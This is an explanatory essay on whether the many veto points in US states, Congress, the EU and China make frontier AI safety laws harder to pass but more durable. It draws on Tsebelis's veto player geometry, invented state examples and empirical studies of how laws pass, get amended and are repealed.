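# Do many veto points make AI safety law harder to pass but more durable?

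## The claim, the terms and the three systems compared

A veto point is a stage in lawmaking at which someone can stop a proposal, such as a vote in a second chamber, a governor's signature or a court's review. Political scientists have argued for decades that countries with many veto points change their laws slowly. Applied to AI safety law, the argument implies that many veto points make it harder to pass rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). Rules that do pass should be more durable, because anyone who wants to repeal them has to get past the same veto points.

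Most discussion covers only the first half of the claim, about passing a law. In *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, Patashnik and Weaver (2020) complain that policy analysts ask whether a proposal can win the votes but rarely ask what will sustain it afterwards. Drawing on the American health insurance law of 2010, they point to the supporters a policy gains once it is running. This support is separate from the number of people who can block repeal, so a law might last for reasons unrelated to veto points.

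The claim affects what people who want frontier AI rules should ask for. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) reviewed two years of safety advocacy and found mostly failures and "precarious achievements", including a presidential executive order that the next administration could undo. A president can issue or revoke an executive order alone, whereas a statute can take years and require its sponsors to make concessions at every vote. If the claim is right, those concessions help the rules last longer. Otherwise they add no durability, and an executive order looks much better.

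Opponents of state AI laws worry more about durability. Thierer, in his testimony to the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, warned Congress of more than 1,000 pending AI bills across the country and a costly patchwork of state rules. Anyone who shares that concern will fear that a bad law, once passed, will stay. Their preferred remedy is preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers one such draft, and Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes another that would pair preemption with new federal safety powers. But preemption requires a new federal law, which, as LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* points out, needs enough Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, the tactic of refusing to let debate end. Safety advocates face the same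 obstacle when they seek federal legislation.

Durability is not clearly good either, even for someone who cares only about safety. George Tsebelis, the political scientist who developed much of the theory, observes that people who like the current policy want stability and people who dislike it want change. He calls this a tautology, and in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000) he is surprised at how often people ignore it. It is harder to ignore when technology changes quickly. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favours mandatory transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can track, and Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* presents California's approach as a way to gather evidence without freezing the technology. A threshold that suited the models of 2025 would be nearly useless in 2030 if nobody could amend it.

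### Veto points and veto players

Immergut (1990), *Political Arenas*, developed the idea of a veto point by comparing fights over national health insurance in France, Switzerland and Sweden. Private practitioners opposed the same kinds of reform in all three countries. Well over 90% of Swedish doctors belonged to a single association, while French medical unions were split and enrolled perhaps half the profession, yet the Swedish doctors had the least success in stopping reform. Immergut argued that Swiss opponents could defeat a reform by referendum and French ones could put pressure on a weak parliament, while Swedish doctors rarely had any such opportunity. She concluded that there are "veto points within political systems and not veto groups within societies". Immergut (2010), *Political Institutions*, adds that a veto point has an effect only when opponents use it.

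A veto player is a person or body that must agree before the law can change. The definition comes from Tsebelis's *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), which also argues that change gets harder as the number of veto players grows, as their views move apart, and as the members of each one think more alike.

"Veto point" and "veto player" are interchangeable in casual conversation, but they differ when a body has a formal veto and always agrees with some other body. For example, if the same disciplined party holds the majority in both chambers of a legislature, the upper chamber is a veto point because every bill needs its vote, but it adds no veto player because it never blocks anything the lower chamber wants. Tsebelis calls this absorption. His example is the French president, whose signature on government decrees is a formality when the president and the parliamentary majority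 are on the same side. When François Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign, and the government had to put the same measures through parliament as ordinary bills, where he had no veto.

The number of veto players can therefore change without any change to the constitution. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith et al., 2026) reports that Democrats are set to hold both chambers of the US Congress from January 2027, opposite a Republican president. A bill will go through the same stages as in 2026, when Republicans held both chambers and the presidency. If American parties voted as solid blocs, Tsebelis's counting rule would give one veto player before the change and two after it.

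The parties do not vote as solid blocs, so Tsebelis prefers to treat the House, the Senate and the president as three players whose positions are closer in some years than in others. Because of the filibuster, most major bills need 60 of 100 senators to end debate, so they usually need votes from the minority party even when one party controls both chambers and the presidency. Tsebelis says that divided government is built into American institutions.

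### Who must agree

The comparison covers the United States, the European Union and China. The United States appears twice in the table because its states and its Congress both make law.

| Where | Who must agree | What that body does |
|---|---|---|
| US state | Legislature | Passes the bill, in two chambers everywhere except Nebraska |
| US state | Governor | Signs or vetoes; a supermajority of legislators can override (two-thirds in California and New York, three-fifths in Illinois) |
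| US Congress | House of Representatives | Passes the bill by simple majority |
| US Congress | Senate | Passes it by simple majority, but usually needs 60 votes to end debate first |
| US Congress | President | Signs or vetoes; two-thirds of both chambers can override |
| EU | European Commission | Proposes the law; the other two can rarely start without it |
| EU | European Parliament | Approves or amends the text, as the directly elected body |
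| EU | Council of the EU | Approves or amends it for the national governments, normally with 55% of states holding 65% of the population |
| China | Communist Party leadership | Sets the direction and clears major laws in advance |
| China | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Passes statutes |
| China | State Council (the cabinet) | Issues administrative regulations without a vote in the legislature |
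| China | Ministries and agencies, such as the Cyberspace Administration | Issue binding measures in their own fields, often jointly |

Unlike the other rows, the Chinese rows are alternatives, since a statute has to go through the legislature but a ministry can issue a measure without it. Every body in those rows works under the leadership of one party, so a chart of Chinese lawmaking can show many veto points even if there are few veto players. It is hard to judge from outside how few there are, because ministries do disagree with one another, but mostly in private.

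The table understates the Commission's role in repeal. Parliament and Council cannot repeal an EU law unless the Commission first proposes the repeal.

The table leaves out courts because a court can strike down a law, but nobody needs a court's consent to repeal one. Judicial review is therefore a veto point that adds to the risks of a new rule without protecting it from a later legislature. This somewhat weakens the idea that whatever makes a law harder to establish also makes it last.

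### What frontier AI rules require

Most frontier AI rules make developers write down what they are doing about severe risks and disclose it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine American, European and voluntary schemes by the think tank CSIS, found four duties in all of them: have a safety framework, publish it (often with redactions), assess a model's risks, and take steps to reduce them. A safety framework is a document that sets out which catastrophic harms a developer's models might contribute to, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and what the developer does to prevent them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" theirs, according to the bill digest carried by CalMatters, and implementing the framework is the demanding part.

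Incident reports are another common element. The Illinois law gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the authorities, or 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois requires an annual independent audit, in which an outside firm checks the developer's work, but California and New York do not. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a move from disclosure to verification, because regulators had previously relied largely on what companies reported about themselves.

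These rules apply to few companies. According to CSIS, the California and New York laws target models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, from developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's heavier duties start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of that, and its AI Office can also designate smaller models as subject to them.

### Four measures of durability

Whether a rule has lasted depends on what one looks at. Four things can be checked separately, each against the law as enacted:

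- The text survives. The duty is still law: no legislature has repealed it, no court has struck it down, and no federal statute has displaced it (even if the words remain in a state's code).
- The duties start on schedule. Developers have to comply from the date that the law first gave.
- The strictness holds. Developers still have to do as much as the original law demanded, after any amendments and official guidance.
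- Someone enforces the rule. Officials check what developers do and act when they find a breach.

Concessions that sponsors make before enactment are part of how hard a law is to pass, not how durable it is. For example, a law that lost its audit requirements in committee but went unchanged for ten years after enactment still counts as durable.

Researchers who measure regulation make a related distinction between density, roughly how many rules there are, and intensity, how demanding they are. *Regulation and its metrics* (2025) compares this approach with other measures, using EU rules for credit rating agencies, and each measure captures different aspects of how the rules changed. The schedule should be listed separately because frontier AI laws can delay their most demanding duties. The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier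 AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start of the audits, which leaves opponents enough time to ask for another year's delay.

A law can succeed on one measure and fail on the others, as an invented case shows. Suppose a state passes a Model Audit Act in 2027. It requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting 90 days after the state's technology office publishes a list of approved firms. The office must publish the list by January 2028, but it has only two staff and doesn't publish until spring 2030. It then issues guidance that allows an "audit" to be a questionnaire that the developer fills in and the auditor signs. One developer doesn't do even the questionnaire. Only the attorney general can sue, and the attorney general has other priorities. In 2031 the text of the act is unchanged, so judged by repeals alone it is a success. It has failed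 on the other three measures without any vote in the legislature.

### What would count for the claim and against it

Evidence that veto points make AI safety law harder to pass has to come from bills that had majority support but still failed, or lost provisions, because one more veto player refused. Bills that fail because most legislators dislike them don't count, since they would fail under any system. California's SB 1047 fits the description. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) recounts that the legislature passed it and the governor vetoed it. It would count against the claim if strict rules easily got past several veto players with different views. It would also count against the claim if such rules were just as hard to adopt in a system with very few veto players, because the difficulty would then have another cause, perhaps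 industry pressure or doubts about the risks.

Durability is harder to test, because laws tend to last anyway. *Quest for durability* cites Herbert Kaufman's 1976 argument that all public policies eventually become immortal, and Paul Pierson's milder finding that governments seldom dismantle welfare programmes. An AI law's survival is therefore weak evidence that veto points protected it. Better evidence would be an attempt by people with real power to repeal or delay the law that failed because an identifiable veto player would not agree. The evidence would be stronger still if comparable rules that needed only one signature had been revoked in the meantime.

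The survival of a mild law is weak evidence that veto points make laws durable. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed and that those that became law resemble what leading companies already do. A developer that publishes a safety framework anyway has little reason to pay lobbyists to abolish the duty to publish one, so such a law might last just as long in a system with a single veto player. Similar laws in several states also give developers less reason to seek the repeal of any one of them, regardless of veto points. If Illinois repealed its act, developers would still have to make much the same disclosures in California and New York.

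A law that passed through many veto players, and that the same players then postponed or softened within a few years, would be evidence against the durability half of the claim. So would a rule that officials stripped of most of its effect without a vote, at least on the measures of strictness and enforcement. In preemption cases, the veto players that matter are federal. A state law that survives a federal attempt to displace it does so because of the Senate's 60-vote rule or a president, regardless of how many hurdles it cleared in its own state capital.

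Time is short for all of this. SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, and the Illinois audits will not begin before 2028.

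## Why the votes that block a law can also protect it

AI safety laws have little track record, so the case that vetoes will protect them rests mostly on theory for now. The argument is older than Tsebelis's work. In *The Independent Judiciary in an Interest-Group Perspective*, Landes and Posner (1975) treated laws as deals between legislators and organised groups, and asked why any group would pay for a law that the next Congress could cancel. They answered that a second chamber, committees and filibusters hinder repeal as well as enactment, which makes a law more costly for its supporters to obtain but also more valuable to them. They expected the gain to exceed the added cost, because a modest increase in the cost of passing a law could multiply the time it stays in force.

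Landes and Posner also calculated how much a law's value depends on how long it is meant to last. With an interest rate of 10% and a 20% chance in each period that a court nullifies the law, a law meant to run for ten periods or more is worth between 2.8 and 2.9 times as much to its beneficiaries as a law that runs for one. Courts are a risk in that calculation, but Landes and Posner argued that they can also protect a law. Suppose dairy farmers obtain a tax on margarine, and the next Congress dislikes the tax but lacks the votes to repeal it. Judges who did whatever the current Congress wanted would refuse to enforce the tax, in effect repealing it, while independent judges would keep applying it. Independent courts therefore also give an AI law some protection against a later legislature that would like to see it ignored.

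### A governor, an assembly and a senate

Tsebelis puts the argument in geometric terms. Each veto player has an ideal point, the policy that player would choose alone, and prefers policies closer to it. The status quo is the policy in force when someone makes a proposal. The winset is the set of policies that every veto player prefers to the status quo, so any replacement must come from it. The core is the set of policies that nobody can replace, because any change would leave at least one veto player worse off.

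Suppose an invented state rates the strictness of frontier AI rules from 0 to 10. At 0 there are no rules, 4 might mean published safety frameworks and incident reports, 8 might add yearly audits with heavy fines, and 10 might mean a licence before every large training run. The governor's ideal point is 2, the Assembly's is 5 and the Senate's is 8. All three must agree to pass or change a law. For simplicity, the example ignores veto overrides and treats each chamber as a single voter. The state has no law yet, so the status quo is 0.

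The governor wants 2 and prefers anything between 0 and 4 to having no law, since 0 and 4 are both two steps from 2. The Assembly, at 5, prefers anything between 0 and 10 to having no law, and so does the Senate. The winset, which is the set of policies that all three prefer to the status quo, therefore lies between 0 and 4. When the status quo is 0, the winset always extends to twice the ideal point of the most lenient veto player.

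Where the law ends up within the winset depends on who the agenda setter is, meaning the player whose proposal the others must accept or reject. If the governor could make the proposal, the law would be 2. If the Senate makes it, senators ask for as much as the governor will sign, which is 4 (or just under, since the governor is indifferent at exactly 4). The Senate can't get 8 however well it bargains. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, adds that the right to propose matters less when the winset is small, because the proposer has fewer acceptable policies to choose from.

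This assumes that the Senate knows the governor's position. If senators believe the governor is at 2 but the true position is 1.5, they will send a bill at 4 and get a veto, though a bill just under 3 would have passed. *Veto players, policy change, and institutional design*, by Dragu and Simpson, studies two veto players who agree on the direction of change but are unsure of each other's preferences. The players' joint welfare is highest under an arrangement that enacts the ideal policy of whichever player is closer to the status quo. With the governor at 2, that would mean a law at 2.

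Suppose the state passes its law at 4. This new status quo lies in the core, which runs from 2 to 8. The governor would like to weaken the law, but the Assembly and the Senate would refuse because both would lose from the change. They would like to tighten it, but the governor would refuse, so the law stays at 4.

The governor weakened this law but does not help protect it. Without the governor's veto, the Senate could have obtained a law at 8, which the Assembly would still have preferred to nothing, and that law would also have been safe as long as the Senate didn't change its mind. The veto made the law four points less strict and adds no protection, because this governor would sign a bill that weakened it to 2. A veto that blocks a stricter law now can protect the weaker one later only if the office changes hands. If a stricter governor takes over just as the two chambers lose interest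 in AI safety, the same veto becomes the law's main defence. The claim that "the same veto points" block and protect laws is therefore true of offices, but only sometimes true of the people who hold them.

### After an election

Now suppose an election moves the governor to 1, the Assembly to 3 and the Senate to 3.5. All three think 4 is too strict, so the law is outside the core and they can agree to weaken it. But the Senate prefers 4 to anything below 3, because 4 is only half a point from its ideal. The winset is therefore 3 to 4, and the law loses at most one point of strictness. If the Senate drafts the amendment, the law loses half a point. The law may not change at all, because Tsebelis expects players to leave a policy alone when they could change it only slightly and negotiating takes effort.

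In some states, by contrast, the governor can regulate by order, without the legislature. A governor who prefers 8 enacts 8, and a successor who prefers 1 cuts it to 1. Tsebelis writes that when one person decides, policy follows that person's views and then their successor's.

The order's strictness falls from 8 to 1, while the statute's falls from 4 to 3 at worst. Neither is better in general. If strictness adds up year by year, the statute does better only if the lenient period lasts more than twice as long as the strict one. With four strict years followed by eight lenient ones, for example, both total 40. Someone who thinks the next few years of AI development matter most could reasonably choose the order, even if they expect a successor to revoke it.

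The protection is also limited, because a law can lose up to twice the distance between it and the strictest veto player. In the example that distance was half a point, so the law could lose at most one point. If the election had instead left the three players at 0.5, 1 and 1.5, each of them would be nearer to 0 than to 4, and full repeal would pass. Ten more veto players at the same end of the line would not stop it, because they would support it too. Colorado's near-unanimous repeal of its AI act is the sort of event that adding veto players does not prevent.

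### Number, distance and cohesion

Tsebelis's three results, on the number of veto players, their distance apart and their cohesion, all follow from this geometry.

Adding a veto player never makes change easier, because a new player can only remove policies from the winset. But it doesn't always make change harder. Suppose the invented state goes back to its original players at 2, 5 and 8, and also requires the consent of a technology commission at 6. With no law in force, the commission prefers every policy up to 10 over the status quo, so the winset is still 0 to 4. The core is also still 2 to 8. The commission has a real veto, but whenever it has a reason to use it, another player does too. A player can therefore be absorbed without sharing a party with another player. Under Tsebelis's absorption rule, any player whose ideal point lies among those of the existing players has no effect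 on policy stability, which is why he warns against just counting veto players.

A commission at 1 would shrink the winset to between 0 and 2, so the state could pass only half as strict a law. A commission at 9 would not hinder the law's passage, since the winset from 0 would still reach 4. After the election that moved the other players to 1, 3 and 3.5, the core would run from 1 to 9, so the law at 4 would survive unchanged. In this geometry, the way to make a safety law last with the least hindrance to passing it is to give a body that is stricter than everyone else, and likely to stay that way, a veto over changes to the law. The other players would still have to agree to create such a body.

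The second result is that as veto players move apart along a line, the winset shrinks or stays the same, and stability rises. The commission at 1 also illustrates this, because it has the same effect as moving the governor from 2 to 1.

The third result is about cohesion, or how far the members of a single chamber agree with one another. Divisions inside a chamber have no effect when a bill covers one issue, because a simple majority then behaves like its middle member, but they start to matter when a bill covers two. Tsebelis imagines three legislators voting by majority on the size of the defence and social security budgets. Unless their preferred budgets lie on one straight line when plotted, two of them can always find a combination they both prefer to the status quo, whatever it is. More packages can therefore win over a divided chamber than a united one, which makes policy less stable.

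The US Senate's 60-vote supermajority rule works as if one senator towards each end of the chamber held a personal veto. Political scientists call these senators pivots. As senators' political positions move apart, so do the pivots, and policy gets harder to change. *Veto Players and Policy Development* (Hirsch and Shotts, 2025) finds that these pivots have moved apart faster than the middle members of the two parties.

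Tsebelis says that many veto players whose views are far apart are enough to guarantee stability, but that stability can exist without them. A lone decider who likes a law will leave it in place. The theory is therefore consistent with a rule either lasting for years under one-party government or disappearing suddenly. A large change that some veto player clearly opposed at the time would count against the theory.

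### What happens if nobody agrees

The argument so far assumes that the law stays as it is if the players fail to agree. Tsebelis notes that the starting point is more accurately called the default outcome, the policy that applies if the players agree on nothing new. He mostly writes "status quo" because the two are usually the same. They differ when a law has an expiry date (a sunset clause) or a future start date, and the same vetoes can then lead to a change in the law by blocking an extension or a delay.

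Suppose the law at 4 expires after five years. If the players don't renew it, policy returns to 0, so they bargain from the same position as before the law existed. The table shows the results for four governors, with the Assembly still at 5 and a Senate at 8 making the proposals.

| Governor's ideal point at renewal | Permanent law at 4 | The same law with an expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | stays at 4 | lapses to 0 |
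| 1 | stays at 4 | at most 2 |
| 2 | stays at 4 | at most 4 |
| 3 | stays at 4 | at most 6 |

A governor who opposes any regulation can't repeal the permanent law but can end the expiring one by doing nothing. Expiry dates don't always hurt, though, as the last row shows. A governor at 3 would refuse to tighten a permanent law from 4, but would accept anything up to 6 if the alternative were no law at all. If the players come to take the risks of AI more seriously, an expiry date gives the stricter side another chance to tighten the law.

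A fixed start date has the opposite effect. If the legislature passes the law in 2026 and the duties begin in 2028, developers have no duties in 2027, but the default outcome is already 4. Opponents who want a delay must pass a new law before the start date, and in the original example the Assembly and the Senate would both reject it. If the duties begin only when officials take some further step, such as approving a list of auditors, the default outcome is that the duties never begin, which favors the opponents.

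But the default outcome can be bad for everyone. Suppose a law takes effect before companies have the technical standards they need to comply, so that a law designed as a 4 would in practice burden them as much as a 9. All three players, including the Senate at 8, would then prefer something milder, and a delay could pass easily. EU lawmakers faced this kind of deadline when they postponed parts of the AI Act.

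### Durability as a reason to refuse

Landes and Posner considered how a law's durability adds to its value for supporters, but durability also adds to the harm that opponents expect. Dziuda and Loeper (2011), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, study players whose preferences change over time and who know that whatever they agree on today will be tomorrow's status quo. In their example, every party may want to spend more public money in a recession, but fiscal conservatives hesitate because they expect liberals to block a return to lower spending when the economy recovers. Liberals resist cuts in a boom for the same reason, so each side turns down policies it currently prefers.

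The same thing can happen to the governor at 2. Suppose this governor expects to serve two terms and to become more lenient by the second, with an ideal point of 1. Without a law, policy is two steps from the governor's ideal in the first term and one step in the second, for a total of three. A permanent law at 4 would be two steps away and then three, for a total of five. The strictest permanent law the governor will sign is 3, which is one step away and then two, for a total of three. The law is a point less strict from the start because the governor expects it to last. If the law expires after the first term, the governor can accept 4 again.

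According to Dziuda and Loeper, requiring more players to agree makes this worse in two ways. Disagreement becomes more likely, and each player then expects the status quo to last longer. Players therefore have more reason to defend a status quo they favour, and voting becomes more partisan. The published version of the paper, *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (2016), shows that sufficiently patient players can reach complete gridlock even when their preferences are almost the same. In *Dynamic Pivotal Politics* (2018), Dziuda and Loeper find that the effect is stronger when the policy environment is more volatile and when players expect their successors to be more polarised. They conclude that earlier research had underestimated how much checks and balances slow change.

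AI policy looks like a bad case on both counts. Nobody can confidently predict what models will be able to do in five years, so legislators have good reason to fear being stuck with a rule that no longer fits. Dziuda and Loeper recommend sunset clauses for this problem. As the table above shows, a sunset clause makes a law easier to pass but also lets opponents end it without its supporters' agreement.

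### Who the players are and what they want

Applying the geometry to real politics requires a list of veto players and their ideal points. Ganghof (2003) argues in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* that researchers have too much freedom in choosing both. He cites a study of pension reform in which the British government, supposedly a single veto player, made concessions to its opponents. The study preserved the veto explanation by splitting the British executive into several players. Ganghof suggests that ministers may instead have made concessions because they learned more about the economic or electoral drawbacks of their plan.

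Preferences are even harder to identify because nobody can observe them directly. Researchers infer them from behaviour, often the same behaviour they are trying to explain. For example, concluding from a governor's veto that the bill lay outside the governor's preferred range only restates the veto. Ganghof doubts the statistical tests of the theory for related reasons. He considers the theory a coherent framework that researchers can use to build testable claims if they add assumptions about what the players want.

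Ganghof also distinguishes politicians' goals from their beliefs about which policies will achieve them. When the United States cut tax rates in 1986, other rich countries followed, including Australia and New Zealand, whose left-wing governments had no general wish to cut taxes for the rich. He attributes this to finance ministers changing their minds about what high rates would do. If all the veto players in a country change their minds together, it hardly matters how many there are. This is a serious worry for AI law because beliefs about a rule's effects rest on so little experience. A legislator who wants to prevent AI-assisted bioterrorism could come to think that published safety frameworks help, or that they are useless paperwork, without any change in that goal. A large enough accident could shift every veto player's position within a week.

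Tsebelis tends to assume that courts won't block laws that politicians agree on, since politicians appoint judges whose views they know. Ganghof answers that judges may share the politicians' broad aims and still reach different conclusions about a particular law. In Germany, parties and judges both accept that the state should tax different kinds of income equally. But the parties keep making exceptions for budgetary and electoral reasons, while the Constitutional Court can insist on the principle because it doesn't have to balance a budget or win votes.

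Another objection is that veto players differ in what they will accept. In Tsebelis's theory, a player accepts any improvement, even a small one, if nothing better is on offer. Ganghof points out that an opposition party may refuse a small improvement because voters would give the government the credit. He measures this with a sacrifice ratio, which is the farthest a new policy can be from a player's ideal point and still be accepted, divided by the status quo's distance from that point. Tsebelis in effect sets the ratio at 1. If the governor at 2 belongs to a rival party and has a ratio of 0.6, the strictest bill that can pass falls from 4 to 3.2. A stubborn veto player also protects an existing law better. After the election, a Senate at 3.5 with the same ratio would let the law fall from 4 only to 3.2, while a Senate that cared only about policy would let it fall to 3. Junior partners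 in a coalition may have ratios above 1, because they gain from being seen to get things done.

Tsebelis's partial reply is that predicting the exact content of a law requires detailed knowledge of the players and of who sets the agenda, but predicting that many players with widely differing preferences won't move far from the status quo requires much less. The claim about AI law is mostly the second kind of prediction. Ganghof recommends that researchers carefully justify which players they include and what preferences they assign to them. For an AI bill, that means using evidence from before the decisive vote, such as a governor's earlier statements or a party's record on similar bills.

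Ganghof also notes that this result depends heavily on ruling out side payments. If players who care about different things can trade, even a large number of them may agree on a change. Tsebelis concedes in *Veto Players* that such trades happen, but he leaves them out because they make almost any outcome possible and systematic analysis breaks down. The core may therefore not protect a law against these trades. The Assembly at 5 will never vote to weaken the law at 4 in a standalone bill, but it might in a budget that gives it something it wants more.

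### Who bothers to write a good bill

The geometry takes the possible laws as given, but somebody has to write them, and a well-written law may appeal to people who dislike its strictness. *Veto Players and Policy Entrepreneurship* (Hirsch and Shotts 2015) gives every policy a quality as well as a position. Quality covers whatever all the players value, such as lower costs or efficient administration. A player's satisfaction equals the policy's quality minus the square of its distance from the player's ideal point. Producing quality takes a lot of work, all of which falls to the drafter.

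In the earlier example, with players at 2, 5 and 8, nobody could change the law at 4. Now suppose the Senate, at 8, can improve a bill's quality, but each unit of quality costs it twice what it gains from that quality itself. Hirsch and Shotts show that the drafter aims for a weighted average of its own ideal point and that of the veto player most opposed to the change, here the governor at 2. When the cost is twice the gain, the weights are equal, so the Senate aims for 5. Moving the law from 4 to 5 raises the governor's squared distance from 4 to 9, so the Senate has to add five units of quality to keep the governor's consent. If quality costs the Senate four times what it gains, the target drops to 3.5. The Senate doesn't want to move the law below 4, so it drafts no bill and the law stays where it is.

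Opponents can use the same method. If the governor can produce quality with very little effort, at 1.2 times its worth, the target is 3, and the governor can persuade the Senate to accept a weaker law by adding nine units of quality. The core protects a law only against proposals that are no better made than the law. A clumsy AI statute with duplicate reporting duties is more exposed than its position on the line suggests, because a rival can offer to tidy it up and weaken it in the same bill.

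Hirsch and Shotts (2025) model two competing drafters, one on each side. If the veto players are moderate, both sides write proposals. If the veto players are further apart, the side that likes the status quo stops drafting, because it has little to gain and knows that a veto protects it. If they are very far apart, neither side drafts anything. Veto players leave a centrist worse off in the first and last cases but may help in the middle one, because the side that wants change must write a moderate, well-made bill to get past a hostile veto. Hirsch and Shotts think the US Senate has passed through all three stages since the 1970s and is now in gridlock.

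Veto players may also help reform pass. In *The Contribution of Veto Players to Economic Reform* (2010), Gehlbach and Malesky show formally that extra veto players may weaken special interests that prefer an inefficient version of a reform. In the same model, reversals are less likely when there are several veto players. An earlier draft, *The Role of Veto Players in Economic Reform* (2007), describes a narrower case in which adding a veto player may make change more likely if the veto players agree on its direction and the new one sets the agenda. This is compatible with Tsebelis's first result, which concerns the range of policies that could pass, not the chance that one of them does.

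Hirsch and Shotts's argument about drafting applies to AI law only if the drafter, the deciding body and the opposing veto player all value at least one of the same features in a bill. Clear definitions and a single reporting form probably qualify. But safety advocates think much of what companies call better drafting, such as narrower definitions of an incident or longer deadlines for reporting one, makes the law weaker, so offering more of it would not win their consent.

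## What studies of older laws found about passage and survival

### Coalitions that disagree

Most tests of whether veto players make laws harder to pass use European coalition governments, counting each governing party as a veto player. *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (Tsebelis 1999) covers laws and government decrees on working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries from 1981 to 1991, drawn from an International Labour Organization database and an encyclopedia of labour law. Governments passed fewer significant laws when their parties were further apart ideologically. They passed more when they stayed in office longer and when their views differed more from the previous government's.

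He had only 75 laws, an average of five per country over the whole period. Angelova, Bäck and colleagues built a much larger sample for *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (2017). They hand-coded more than 1,000 country reports from the Economist Intelligence Unit and the OECD, and found about 5,600 reforms of social, labour, economic and tax policy in 13 countries over 20 years. For each government, they used election manifestos to measure the ideological distance between its leftmost and rightmost parties.

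Across all governments, this distance had no detectable effect on the number of reforms, but it did in minimal winning cabinets, which are coalitions that would lose their majority if any one party left. When such a cabinet goes from almost no internal distance to a very large one, the model predicts about 5.6 fewer reforms a year, or 32% of the average output. Tsebelis's smaller study also found a statistically significant effect only in minimal winning cabinets.

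The theory should work best for minimal winning cabinets. An oversized coalition has more parties than it needs and can outvote one of them. A minority government needs opposition votes, but a count of governing parties doesn't include the opposition. American lawmaking looks more like the minimal winning case, since a bill needs both chambers and usually the president. But Angelova and colleagues left presidents and second chambers out of their main analysis. They also counted small changes, such as a five-day qualification period for unemployment benefits, so their 32% can't be applied to a major AI statute.

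Other influences were about as large. Governments introduced roughly 26% more reforms in years when the economy shrank, and about 25% more when their views were far from their predecessor's than when they were close. The earlier studies that Angelova and colleagues review have mixed results. A study of labour market reforms in 20 democracies supports the theory, a study of Irish bills from 1949 to 2000 finds only a marginal effect, and a study of 52 international labour conventions finds none.

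### Bills that arrive already negotiated

Counting laws reveals little about how a veto affects a particular bill. In *Veto Players and Welfare State Change*, Däubler followed 341 bills on pensions, family benefits and similar entitlements in Belgium, Germany and the UK between 1987 and 2003. Cabinets introduced 146 of them, and members or groups of the governing parties introduced the other 195. Däubler modelled the time each bill took to become law, treating bills that failed or expired as not yet adopted.

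The theory predicted the fate of the governing parties' own bills well. These bills took longer and were less likely to pass when the government had more parties or when those parties were further apart politically. An opposition-controlled second chamber delayed bills that needed its consent, but neither opposition control nor the consent requirement alone made a statistically significant difference.

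None of this affected cabinet bills, about 96% of which became law, compared with 25% of the governing parties' bills. Däubler thinks cabinets settle their disputes before introducing bills, and hold back or renegotiate those that a hostile chamber would block. The vetoes may therefore have shaped cabinet bills at a stage the data don't cover. The same problem applies to AI bills, whose sponsors can make most of their concessions before introducing them.

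Evidence from US states goes against the claim more directly. *Divided We Reform?* covers state welfare reforms from 1978 to 2010 and finds that states were around 25% more likely to adopt a reform under divided government than under unified government. The result held in close elections, where chance plays a large part in who wins, so other differences between states are less likely to explain it. The proposed explanation is that the governor, the senate and the house compete to offer policies.

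Hirsch and Shotts's model also includes competing drafters. The finding about state reforms covers only whether a state adopted a reform, not how far the reform went, so vetoes could still make laws milder. But it is a reason not to assume that split control of a state government will stop an AI bill.

### How to measure survival

Survival is harder to measure than passage because many laws are still in force when a study ends. Statisticians call these laws censored, meaning that researchers know how long the laws have lasted so far but not when they will end.

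Suppose a study follows four laws. Legislators repeal one after two years and another after six, while the other two are still in force after four and eight years. The four laws were in force for a combined 20 years, so two repeals give a rate of 10% a year. Dropping the two surviving laws would raise the rate to two repeals in eight years, or 25% a year. Treating the survivors as permanent would understate the risk of repeal, because legislators could still repeal them later.

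A yearly rate also allows comparisons between laws of different ages. Lewis (2002) studied US federal agencies from 1946 to 1997 and found that 62% of those created in that period had been terminated. That share shows that agencies are not immortal, but it combines agencies that had existed for decades with new ones. Lewis therefore also estimated how the risk of termination changed over time. It rose when an agency's opponents gained power, and he names political turnover as one of the main causes.

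Researchers also disagree about what counts as the end of a law. Jordan Ragusa, who studies repeals in Congress, counts a landmark law as repealed if Congress removes at least one major provision, according to the political science site Good Authority. Others count any significant amendment as the end of a law. These studies mostly cover only the first of the four measures of durability, whether the text survives.

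### Who was in power, and when

Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that significant laws passed by Congress were less durable when written by diverse coalitions than when written by strong, unified ones. If being hard to pass made laws last, those that needed the agreement of both parties should instead have been the most durable. Divided government and disagreement between the House and Senate at the time of enactment both affected a law's chances of lasting. Maltzman and Shipan argue that a unified coalition can protect its policy from later changes.

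They measure durability by whether Congress amends the law, and an amendment can strengthen a law as well as weaken it. A frontier AI law that gained an audit requirement after three years would count as less durable on this measure, even though the requirement made it stricter. The result is therefore strong evidence that compromise laws get amended, but weaker evidence that they become less strict.

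*Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* (Ragusa and Birkhead 2015) counts 89 major congressional repeals between 1877 and 2012. Repeals rise sharply when the majority party is united, and when it has just returned to power after a long time in the minority, as the Republicans did in 1994. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* adds that repeals become more likely as voters remove the coalition that passed a law, and less likely when the House and Senate are further apart. This last result supports the claim that veto points make laws more durable, because two chambers that disagree have trouble repealing laws.

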